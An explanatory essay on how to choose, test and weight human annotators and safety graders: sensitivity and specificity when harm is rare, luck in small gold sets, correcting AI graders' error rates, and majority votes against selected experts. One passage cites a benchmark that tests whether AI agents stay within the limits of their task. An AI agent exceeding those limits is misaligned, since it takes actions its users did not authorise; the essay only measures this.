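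Removing doubtful samples can still make sense for training, but teams should measure agreement either before removing any, as *IF-RewardBench* did, or on new items that weren't used in the filtering.

### How to select and recheck annotators

1. Have at least two experts label possible gold items separately and write down their reasons. Use an item only if they agree on both the answer and the reason, and leave matters of taste out of the test.
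2. Test the candidates, keep everyone's scores, and shrink them towards the average. Use the shrunken scores to decide how many errors to expect and how many labels to buy.
3. On matters of taste, check effort through written reasons and attention tests, without scoring people on agreement. Compare the chosen group's backgrounds and preferences with those of the people who will use the model, and recruit more widely if they differ.
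4. Mix new gold items into the first few weeks of work, and pay a random sample of the rejected candidates to judge the same items. Use the chosen group's new score to correct the number of wrong labels you expect.
5. Set the rule for removing people in advance, and allow for bad luck. An annotator who is right 86% of the time will score below 80% on 50 gold items about one time in 12, so retest people before dismissing them.
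6. Publish how many people applied, passed, left and lost their places, along with the chosen group's scores at entry and afterwards. Give the agreement between annotators before any filtering.

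## What does this mean for choosing people to grade safety?

Safety graders decide whether what an AI system has written or done is harmful or breaks a policy. Developers use their verdicts to report how often the system fails, and to check the AI models that grade outputs in bulk. Harmful outputs are usually rare, so a selection test may contain only a few of them, and a grader can get a few right by luck.

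### Two kinds of mistake

If 2% of outputs are harmful, a grader who passes everything is 98% accurate and catches nothing. Scoring the harmful and safe outputs separately exposes this:

sensitivity = harmful outputs flagged / all harmful outputs

specificity = safe outputs passed / all safe outputs

The grader who passes everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% is far more useful but only 94.9% accurate on the same outputs, so an employer who ranked the two by accuracy would hire the less useful one.

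*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared two AI graders with human labels on 1,250 chatbot responses, each judged for four kinds of harm. Only 146 of the 5,000 human labels (2.9%) were for harmful content, so a grader that passed everything would have been 97.1% accurate. DeepSeek V3.1 was more accurate than GPT-5 (96.2% against 93.4%) but caught less of the harm (32% against 48%).

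Accuracy is misleading in the same way when safe outputs are rare. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), on the safety of AI counsellors, an AI grader agreed with one expert on 86.8% of samples, but the kappa was only 0.327. The published figures imply that the expert judged only nine of 91 samples safe, and the AI grader rated five of those nine unsafe.

Selecting on sensitivity alone would favour people who flag everything. Statisticians often combine the two measures as sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), which is 0 for anyone who passes everything, flags everything or tosses a coin. An employer who cares more about missed harm can give sensitivity more weight, but should still set a minimum for specificity, because false alarms can swamp a reported failure rate:

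reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If 2% of outputs are harmful, the useful grader above would label 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% of all outputs harmful, more than three times the true rate.

### Ten out of ten

Suppose a selection test includes ten harmful items and a candidate catches them all. The 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from about 69% to 100%, because someone who catches 69% of harmful items would still get a perfect score about one time in 40. The candidate would have to catch 72 harmful items without a miss to raise the lower end to 95%.

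Testing many candidates makes a perfect score even less informative. If 40 graders all truly catch 85% of harmful outputs, each has a 20% chance of catching ten out of ten (0.85¹⁰), so about eight will get a perfect score. An employer who keeps those eight has in effect chosen at random. On ten new harmful items, each would catch 8.5 on average, the same as the 32 rejected graders, and only one or two of the eight would catch all ten again.

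Real graders differ in sensitivity, the share of harmful items they catch. If their true sensitivities average 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with ten harmful items has a reliability of about 0.17. By Kelley's formula, graders with perfect scores should catch 87.5% of new harmful items, and the others about 84%. The test would need 50 harmful items to reach a reliability of 0.5, and 200 to reach 0.8.

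A holdout test for graders needs safe items as well as harmful ones. Some people catch every harmful item because they are strict rather than perceptive. Their strictness, and so their high sensitivity, may persist on the holdout set, where only their false alarms on safe items will distinguish them from perceptive graders.

*Beyond Belief* (2026), a paper on how easily misinformation sways AI models, relied on a check of this size. A third annotator settled ten disputed grades, and the rulings counted only if that person matched the first two annotators on ten hidden items where those two agreed. The third annotator matched all ten, but someone who is right 85% of the time would pass such a check about one time in five. Items on which two people already agree are also probably easier than disputed ones.

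### Adding more harmful items

When 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample needs about 2,500 outputs to include 50 harmful ones. Some dangers are much rarer. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample would need about half a million messages to include 50 of these. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations picked because they are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates on these conversations don't represent ordinary use.

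An employer can enrich a gold set in the same way, for example with 50 harmful and 50 safe items. This needn't bias sensitivity or specificity, because each is measured on only one kind of item. But it raises the share of flags that are right. For the useful grader, that share would be 95% on the enriched set but only 27% at work, where 2% of outputs are harmful.

Enrichment can also hide which kind of mistake has more effect on the reported harm rate. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers labelled 112 of 200 responses unsafe, and an AI grader agreed with them on 93%. Thirteen of the grader's 14 errors were missed harm, so the paper concludes that its reported harm rates are slightly too low. That is right when harm is common, but if fewer than about 9% of responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, false alarms would outnumber misses and the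 reported rates would be too high. The 9% threshold is very uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm among 88 safe responses.

How a team finds harmful items for its test also affects the results. Blatant examples make graders look better than they are, and graders who see harm in half the items may be more alert than they will be at work. If an AI filter supplies the items, the test will leave out any harm that the filter misses.

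Sampling responses by an AI grader's verdicts requires an extra correction. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) had people label 660 responses that an AI grader had flagged and 660 that it had passed. They found 358 unsafe responses among the flagged ones and 88 among the passed ones, so the grader caught 80% of the unsafe responses in the sample. Its sensitivity across all responses would be lower if it passed far more than it flagged, as AI graders usually do. For example, if both groups were random samples and the grader flagged 10% of all responses, it would have caught about 31% of the unsafe ones.

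*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their task, does weight its results back to the full population. It also used a fresh sample, because the first set of human labels had been available while the team developed its AI grader. An expert reviewed 50 records that the grader had flagged and 50 that it had passed, and found 36 violations, all among the flagged records. That gives a sensitivity of 100%. But because the expert checked only 50 passed records, the violation rate among all passed records could still be as high as 7%. Judging by the published figures, the grader passed nearly three-quarters of the records, so its true sensitivity could be as low as about 80%.

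A gold set that is good for choosing graders can be a poor one for estimating failure rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the best mix for correcting an AI grader's mistakes about right and wrong answers. Applied to harm, the ratio of harmful to safe items is

true rate × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) : (1 − true rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))

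For the useful grader and a true rate of 2%, this comes to one harmful item for every 36 safe ones. When harm is this rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from not knowing how often the grader raises false alarms.

### Who grades published evaluations

Health evaluations mostly describe their graders by professional qualifications, while crowd projects describe entrance tests. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench, its test of AI health advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 29 board-certified physicians rate how appropriate possible treatments and other actions were. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, used two physicians per case and a further review to settle their disagreements.

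*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of HealthBench's physicians on whether AI answers met set criteria. Which physician was judging explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. That figure captures only differences in overall strictness, so the choice of physician could still matter for accuracy. A physician who made many mistakes in both directions would have an ordinary pass rate. The differences in strictness are not trivial either. Their standard deviation is about 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly strict physician would pass about 69% of answers and a fairly lenient one about 82%.

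Nobody can tell from these data which physicians are most accurate. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, so a split leaves no majority, and no physician graded the same case twice. Writing clearer items may help more than finding better graders. Physicians split on 28% of cases when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on only about 13% otherwise, even when the medicine itself was uncertain.

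In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained six licensed clinicians to grade 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Three clinicians, one of them a psychologist, graded each conversation. In 113 of the 450 ratings, two of them outvoted the third. The psychologist was outvoted only seven times, compared with about 38 expected by chance. The psychologists may have applied the rules more accurately, or their views may just have been more typical. The most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

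The industry consortium MLCommons contracted two companies to label responses for its safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025). Three raters judged each sampled response, and the majority decided. *AILuminate* identifies mistakes by its AI grader as the largest source of error and recommends clearer instructions and more raters per response. Later work has sometimes used fewer raters. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a follow-up by the same consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had nine reviewers label 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88, and then had one person label the other 819. Hu and colleagues had two annotators label 571 records and one of them label the remaining 679.

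| Source | Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually two physicians per case | No split on 77.5% of cases |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Two physicians per case | 75.6% of criteria (kappa 0.51) |
| OpenAI | Mental-health clinicians | 71% to 77% |
| Bentley and colleagues | Three clinicians per conversation | All three on 74.7% of ratings (alpha 0.77) |
| Wu and colleagues | Three ratings per action | 95.5%, counting ratings within two points of each other |
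| *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* | Three trained annotators per response | All three on 85.4% of responses (kappa 0.79) |

Three people agree unanimously less often than two do, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Pairs of MLCommons annotators agreed about 90% of the time, and pairs of clinicians in the suicide-risk study about 83%. None of these figures measures a grader's sensitivity. The 75.6% agreement in *JHealthBench-L* is about what we'd expect from two physicians who are each right 86% of the time, like the annotators in the earlier example, but only if every criterion had a right answer and the physicians' mistakes were unrelated.

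### Error or a different view of harm?

People may grade the same output differently because they disagree about what is harmful. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents over 2.5 million safety ratings that large, diverse groups of raters gave to 1,340 chatbot conversations. The project balanced the raters' demographic backgrounds and treated differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). But some of the disagreement must be error, and *DICES Dataset* calls for more work on separating sincere beliefs from rater mistakes, poor task design and bad items.

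Scoring graders against a single answer key can count a difference of view as an error. Suppose one group wrote the key, and only that group considers ten of the 50 harmful gold items harmful. A grader from another group who catches 90% of the other 40 items but rates those ten harmless will look careless, with a sensitivity of 72%.

Showing graders the same items again some weeks later is one way to tell careless slips from sincere views, because most slips won't recur and sincere views will. Slips also average out in large groups. If 30% of the 200 raters in one group flag a conversation and 50% of the 200 in another do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who searches 1,340 conversations for the widest gaps will still tend to overestimate them, for the same reason that top scorers are overrated, and should measure them again with new raters.

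In both tests, a shared misunderstanding of the policy would look like a sincere view, so graders' written reasons help, as they do with preference data. When the task is to apply a written policy, the gold answers should follow from its wording, and a grader who thinks the policy is too strict can still apply it correctly. When the question is whether an output offends people, there may be no right answer, and in that case reporting how many people in each group object is more useful than dismissing the minority.

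### AI graders inherit human mistakes

Developers usually validate an AI grader against people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a reported rate for the AI grader's mistakes by rearranging the earlier formula:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a grader not much better than chance. The sensitivity and specificity come from items that people have also graded, and Lee and colleagues treat those human grades as correct.

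Suppose raters are hired for catching ten out of ten harmful outputs on a test, but they actually catch 85% of harmful outputs and raise no false alarms. If an AI grader copies their judgments exactly, correcting its results against theirs changes nothing. A system that produces harmful outputs 10% of the time will then appear to do so 8.5% of the time.

As with reward models, an AI grader that is more accurate than the human raters will look worse than it is when judged against their labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the raters flag 85 of them, and a perfect AI grader flags all 100. Its 15 extra flags will count as false alarms, and a team that adjusts the grader to remove them will teach it to miss the harmful outputs the raters missed.

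The same formula can correct human grades, but only with accurate estimates of the graders' sensitivity and specificity. If 2% of outputs are harmful, graders with a true sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% will report 6.6% as harmful. If the employer believes their sensitivity is 100%, the corrected rate will be 1.7%, a little too low. If the employer has the right sensitivity but believes the specificity is 97%, the corrected rate will be 4.4%, more than double the true rate. Both estimates should therefore come from a holdout set, with plenty of safe items for measuring specificity.

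Replacing people with AI graders may not reduce the need for human labels much. Choi and colleagues had eight AI models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under favourable assumptions, calibrating the checker saved human labels in only six of the 56 pairings, compared with checking a random sample of answers directly.

### When the human baseline is too high

Developers also compare AI systems with people, and a "best human" score from the selection round overstates how accurate the best person is. Among the 40 graders who all catch 85%, the best score on ten harmful items will be 100%. An AI grader that truly catches 92% would seem worse than the best human, although it is better than all 40. A fair comparison tests the AI grader and the chosen people on the same holdout set.

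Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing AI medical advice with the average of 101 generalist physicians. Each physician answered only six cases, so the top score among them would have depended a lot on luck. The average is a fair baseline for generalists, but it doesn't show how the AI systems compare with the specialists those generalists would consult.

A human baseline can also be too high when the people being scored helped write the answer key. On a measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts, the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final key, which reflected their own votes. The study uses 0.756 as its human reference. An AI grader that scored 0.80 would be above that reference but below both physicians' scores against the final key.

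*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each of three senior physicians with the other two, and a fourth physician decides when those two disagree. It accepts its AI grader if the grader's score is no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the grader's 95% interval includes the physicians' average. The AI grader therefore doesn't have to match the luckiest physician's score, but the interval is wider with fewer items, so a mediocre AI grader could pass by the second condition on 50 items and fail on 500.

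## Is it better to pick the best raters or to average more of them?

An organisation can have several people judge each item and take the majority answer or the average, instead of looking for the best raters. Selection makes each rater more accurate on average, while adding raters lets the others outvote one person's mistake. Which method is better value depends on how much raters differ, how well the selection test identifies good ones, what judgements cost and whether raters make the same mistakes.

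### Three chosen raters or five ordinary ones

Suppose three raters vote on a yes-or-no item, each has a probability p of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The table applies this, and the equivalent sums for larger panels, to the running example of 200 annotators.

| Raters voting | Unselected (80% accurate) | Chosen (86%) | Chosen, if the test score were right (93%) |
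|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Three chosen raters are about as accurate as five unselected ones, so selection saves two judgements per item. Testing 200 people on 50 gold items each takes 10,000 judgements, so it takes about 5,000 items to save as many judgements as the test used. Breaking even takes longer if gold items are expensive to write, and there is no saving per item if chosen raters charge five-thirds as much per judgement as unselected ones.

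Taking test scores at face value underestimates the error rate by a larger factor when raters vote. An employer who believed the 93% would expect three chosen raters to get 1.4% of items wrong by majority vote, but they would get 5.3% wrong, nearly four times as many. A single rater's error rate would be only double what the employer expected. The factor is larger for the panel because its vote is wrong when at least two members are wrong, and the chance of that rises roughly with the square of each member's error rate.

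### When raters make the same mistakes

In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an experiment in which more than 5,000 people guessed how many Roman emperors there were. Their average guess was 19.5, and the answer was 134. Stafford assumes that people relied on their memory of famous emperors. If so, asking another 5,000 people wouldn't have helped.

Suppose 10% of the annotators' items are traps like this. In the next table, unselected raters always average 80% accuracy and chosen raters 86%, but who falls for the traps varies.

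| Who falls for the traps | Three chosen | Five unselected | A huge unselected crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no traps | 94.7% | 94.2% | Almost 100% |
| Everybody, every time | 89.5% | 89.0% | 90% |
| Unselected raters 80% of the time, chosen raters 50% | 92.5% | 88.8% | 90% |

If every rater gets the trap items wrong, neither selecting raters nor adding more can raise accuracy above 90%. But if the selected raters get half of those items right, a group of three is more accurate than an unselected crowd of any size. A selection test should therefore include items that most people get wrong.

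Shared mistakes also make a unanimous vote less reliable. When five raters with an accuracy of 80% all agree, they are right 99.9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 83% of the time if all five get the same tenth of the items wrong. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine datasets and found that the relationship varied by domain. A team therefore needs gold items from its own task to learn how far it can trust a large majority.

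Adding people can reduce accuracy. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) reports research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues suggesting that groups of about five to seven are likely to beat larger ones on decisions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. This can happen when most items are easy and a few are slightly misleading. If each person is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, a majority vote of five people is right on 85.7% of all items. A majority vote of 101 is right on only about 80%, because it gets nearly all the misleading items wrong.

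### Superforecasters against a larger crowd

In the last season of the Good Judgment Project, ten teams of superforecasters and a much larger group of ordinary teams forecast the same 136 questions. Atanasov and colleagues compared the accuracy of each group's combined forecasts.

| Forecasters | Method | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 ordinary forecasters | Simple average | 0.228 |
| Ordinary teams | Weighted and adjusted | 0.203 |
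| Two elite teams (24 to 28 people) | Simple average | 0.176 |
| All ten elite teams (139 people) | Simple average | 0.166 |
| All ten elite teams | Weighted and adjusted | 0.156 |

The figure for two elite teams is an average over ten samples, each of which was more accurate than the weighted forecast of the ordinary teams. Using two elite teams instead of all ten worsened the score by only 0.010, far less than the gap between elite and ordinary forecasters.

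The weighted method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. In the ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the middling one. The method also pushed the combined probability away from 50%, such as from 70% to 78%. Together these steps closed about 40% of the gap between the simple averages of the ordinary and elite crowds. The elite crowd's remaining advantage was in discrimination (0.44 against 0.37), while calibration was almost the same. Pushing probabilities away from 50% can make a crowd's forecasts more confident, but it doesn't improve discrimination because it doesn't change which events the crowd rates as more likely.

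Working in elite teams may explain some of the elite crowd's advantage, but probably not most of it, because the superforecasters who traded alone had a similar lead over ordinary traders.

### Small crowds chosen on past results

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recommend well-chosen groups of three to six experts. In a 2014 paper, they used simulations and 90 existing data sets and found that averaging five knowledgeable judges worked well in a wide range of settings. Five is a sensible compromise because averaging five people removes 80% of the noise variance if their errors are unrelated, and a sixth or seventh person would probably be less accurate than the first five. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Soll recommends the approach when there are perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from.

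Fantasy football provides a much larger test, without any elite teams. Each week, everyone playing the game (a "manager") names one footballer as captain, and that footballer's points count double. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, ranked 61,635 managers using results from earlier seasons. For each week of the next season, they picked the captain most popular among the top-ranked managers.

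A manager picked at random earned an average of 212 captain points over the season. The most popular captain choices among all 61,635 managers earned about 280, and the most popular choices among only about 30 random managers did as well. Every crowd of 10,000 or fewer top-ranked managers earned over 300, although 93% of the top 10,000 managers earned less than that individually. Selection and voting both helped, but the crowds overlap and all the results come from one season, so a few lucky captains could have raised every crowd's score.

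Goldstein and colleagues also give a simple model of why large crowds can do worse. The best manager is right 80% of the time, and the chance that manager number m is right is

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98^(m − 1)

The majority vote is most accurate with 61 managers, when it is right about 99.8% of the time. With 10,000 managers it is right only about 62% of the time, because the votes of thousands who are nearly guessing outweigh those of the few who know something. Giving the weaker managers' votes less weight would avoid this.

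When raters are more alike, averaging can do more than selection. Balsdon and colleagues averaged students' ratings on the passport-photo task and measured accuracy as the chance that a matching pair of photos gets a higher rating than a non-matching pair. Accuracy was 0.873 for one student and 0.941 for an average of three. Choosing the three students by their scores from a week earlier raised this further to 0.963. The benefit of adding people levelled off at about eight.

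Teams of three that did well in the first week also tended to do well in the second (correlation of 0.49), mostly because their members were accurate. Some teams did consistently better than their members' accuracy would predict, but this advantage disappeared on a measure that ignores how readily people report a match. Perhaps a student who reports too many matches and one who reports too few make a good team.

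Selecting workers saved money and slightly improved accuracy in a crowd with many careless workers. Adamska, Juźwin and Wierzbicki (2020), in *Picking Peaches or Squeezing Lemons*, had 810 Mechanical Turk workers look for wrong words in ten pairs of texts, then simulated ways of hiring them at $1 per answer. Without selection, the best accuracy was 79%, which took eight answers per task and cost $80. Keeping only workers who did well on their first real task gave 82% accuracy with two answers per task, for about $24 including the screening.

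A timed skill test gave 81% but cost about $56. It predicted poorly who would do well, since only 39 of the 203 best workers on the real tasks had scored above 0.8 on it.

### Rewarding people who correct the crowd

Someone who is often right when the rest of the crowd is wrong can improve its average a lot, and may be a better addition than someone with a better record who is right on the same items as everyone else. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure each forecaster's contribution, which is how much worse the crowd's average would score without them.

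For example, suppose nine people give an event an 80% chance and a tenth person gives it 30%, so the average is 75%. If the event doesn't happen, the tenth person improves the crowd's Brier score from 1.28 to 1.125. If it does happen, they worsen it from 0.08 to 0.125. If the crowd's 80% is well calibrated, dissenting at random won't improve its score in the long run, so the tenth person has to dissent at the right times to help.

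Budescu and Chen compared ways of weighting forecasters, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of 104 events. They predicted each event with weights calculated from the other events. On their scoring scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 75. The simple average of the forecasts scored 83.7. Weighting people by how much they improved the crowd's forecasts, and dropping those who made them worse, raised the score to 88.3. Weighting people by their own past accuracy scored 77.4, which was worse than the simple average.

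Past accuracy may still be useful despite that last result, because the volunteers chose their own events and could have scored well by picking easy ones. Contribution compares people on the same events, and a score adjusted for difficulty might have done better too. Contribution weights kept their advantage on later events, beating the simple average on 71 of 90.

They also tested the method on professional forecasts of European inflation. The simple average scored 57.9, barely better than the 57.2 for treating all seven possible ranges as equally likely. The six people with the highest past contributions scored 62.6, but crowds of fewer than three did worse than the simple average. Six was the best size in hindsight, so another crowd of six would probably have a smaller lead. Weighting can't help much if nobody in the crowd knows the answer, and for economic growth even the weighted forecasts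 scored 54.5, worse than treating the ranges as equally likely.

### The dispute over Cooke's classical model

Engineers and scientists often need estimates of quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their answers to test questions from their own field. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain how it works:

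1. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
2. The expert gets a score for statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. If seven of ten true values fall outside the ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000.
3. The expert also gets a score for information, which is higher for narrower ranges.
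4. The weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone below a cutoff for statistical accuracy gets no weight.

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that less than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of those studies. But the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them, so the result may overstate how well they would work on new questions, just as a top rater's selection score may overstate that rater's accuracy on new items.

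Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in only nine of 14 studies, and luck alone would produce at least nine wins about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five of each. The two experts deserve equal weight, which gives the correct forecast of 50%. Remove one tail, and the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of tails. Removing any other toss also shifts the forecast away from that toss's actual result.

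The example is less damaging than it looks because it assumes an exact tie. Across all possible outcomes of ten tosses, the missing toss is independent of the other nine, so the average score per toss is a fair test of weights based on those nine. However, Clemen's test pooled the predictions before scoring them, so some bias is possible. The example also shows how far a single question can shift the weights, which is a problem for the classical model itself.

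Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies (p = 0.001). *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

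This is good evidence that performance weighting usually improves the combined score, but the improvement depends on the score rewarding narrow ranges. On new questions, performance weights gave more informative ranges, but their average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly needs ranges that contain the truth as often as they should has less reason to use performance weights.

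The weights for individual experts can also be unstable. In one study with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts got some weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it across splits. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

To check whether the experts really differed, the researchers shuffled answers among the members of each panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. The worst scores were harder to explain by luck than the best ones, as was also true for economic forecasters.

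### Weights that allow for luck

Organisations don't have to choose between keeping a few raters and treating everybody equally. If raters' mistakes are unrelated and wrong answers are equally likely on "yes" and "no" items, the most accurate vote gives each rater a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the rater's true accuracy. Someone who tosses a coin gets a weight of zero, so adding weak raters does no harm if their accuracy is known.

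Raw scores are only estimates of raters' true accuracy, and they exaggerate the differences between raters. In the running example, a raw score of 93% gives a weight of 2.59 and a raw score of 67% gives 0.71, so one top scorer outvotes three people from the bottom tenth. Kelley's formula pulls the scores toward the mean, to 86% and 74%. The weights become 1.82 and 1.05, so two people from the bottom tenth outvote the top scorer. Shrinking the scores also prevents a rater with a perfect score from getting infinite weight and deciding every item alone.

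Shrunken weights are a compromise between picking the best raters and averaging everyone equally. If the test has a reliability of 0, all raters get the same weight. As reliability rises, the best raters get more weight. With a short test, equal weights may be nearly as good as shrunken ones and are much harder to get wrong. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* (Huang, Broomell and Golman) cites a proof that equal weighting has less variance than weights fitted by ordinary regression.

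### How much to spend on each

The next table shows how much selection can raise accuracy in different pools. In each case, the average accuracy is 80%, the employer keeps the top tenth, and raters' mistakes are unrelated. For comparison, a majority vote of three unselected raters is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98.0%.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Gold items | One chosen rater | Three chosen raters |
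|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50 | 81% | 91% |
| 5 points | 10 | 83% | 92% |
| 5 points | 50 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 points | 50 | About 92% | About 98% |

If raters are much alike, or the test used to pick them is short, the money for testing is better spent on two more raters per item. If raters differ a lot, averaging three chosen raters can be as accurate as averaging nine unselected ones. A long test is easiest to justify on a large project, because the employer pays for it once but pays for extra raters on every item.

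Correlated mistakes are harder to plan for, because individual scores don't reveal them. An employer can check for them by having several raters judge the same holdout items and scoring their majority answers. If three raters who are each right 86% of the time reach only 90% together, they are making many of the same mistakes. A fourth or fifth rater of the same kind will then help less than the first table suggests, and the employer would do better to look for people who get right the items the panel gets wrong.
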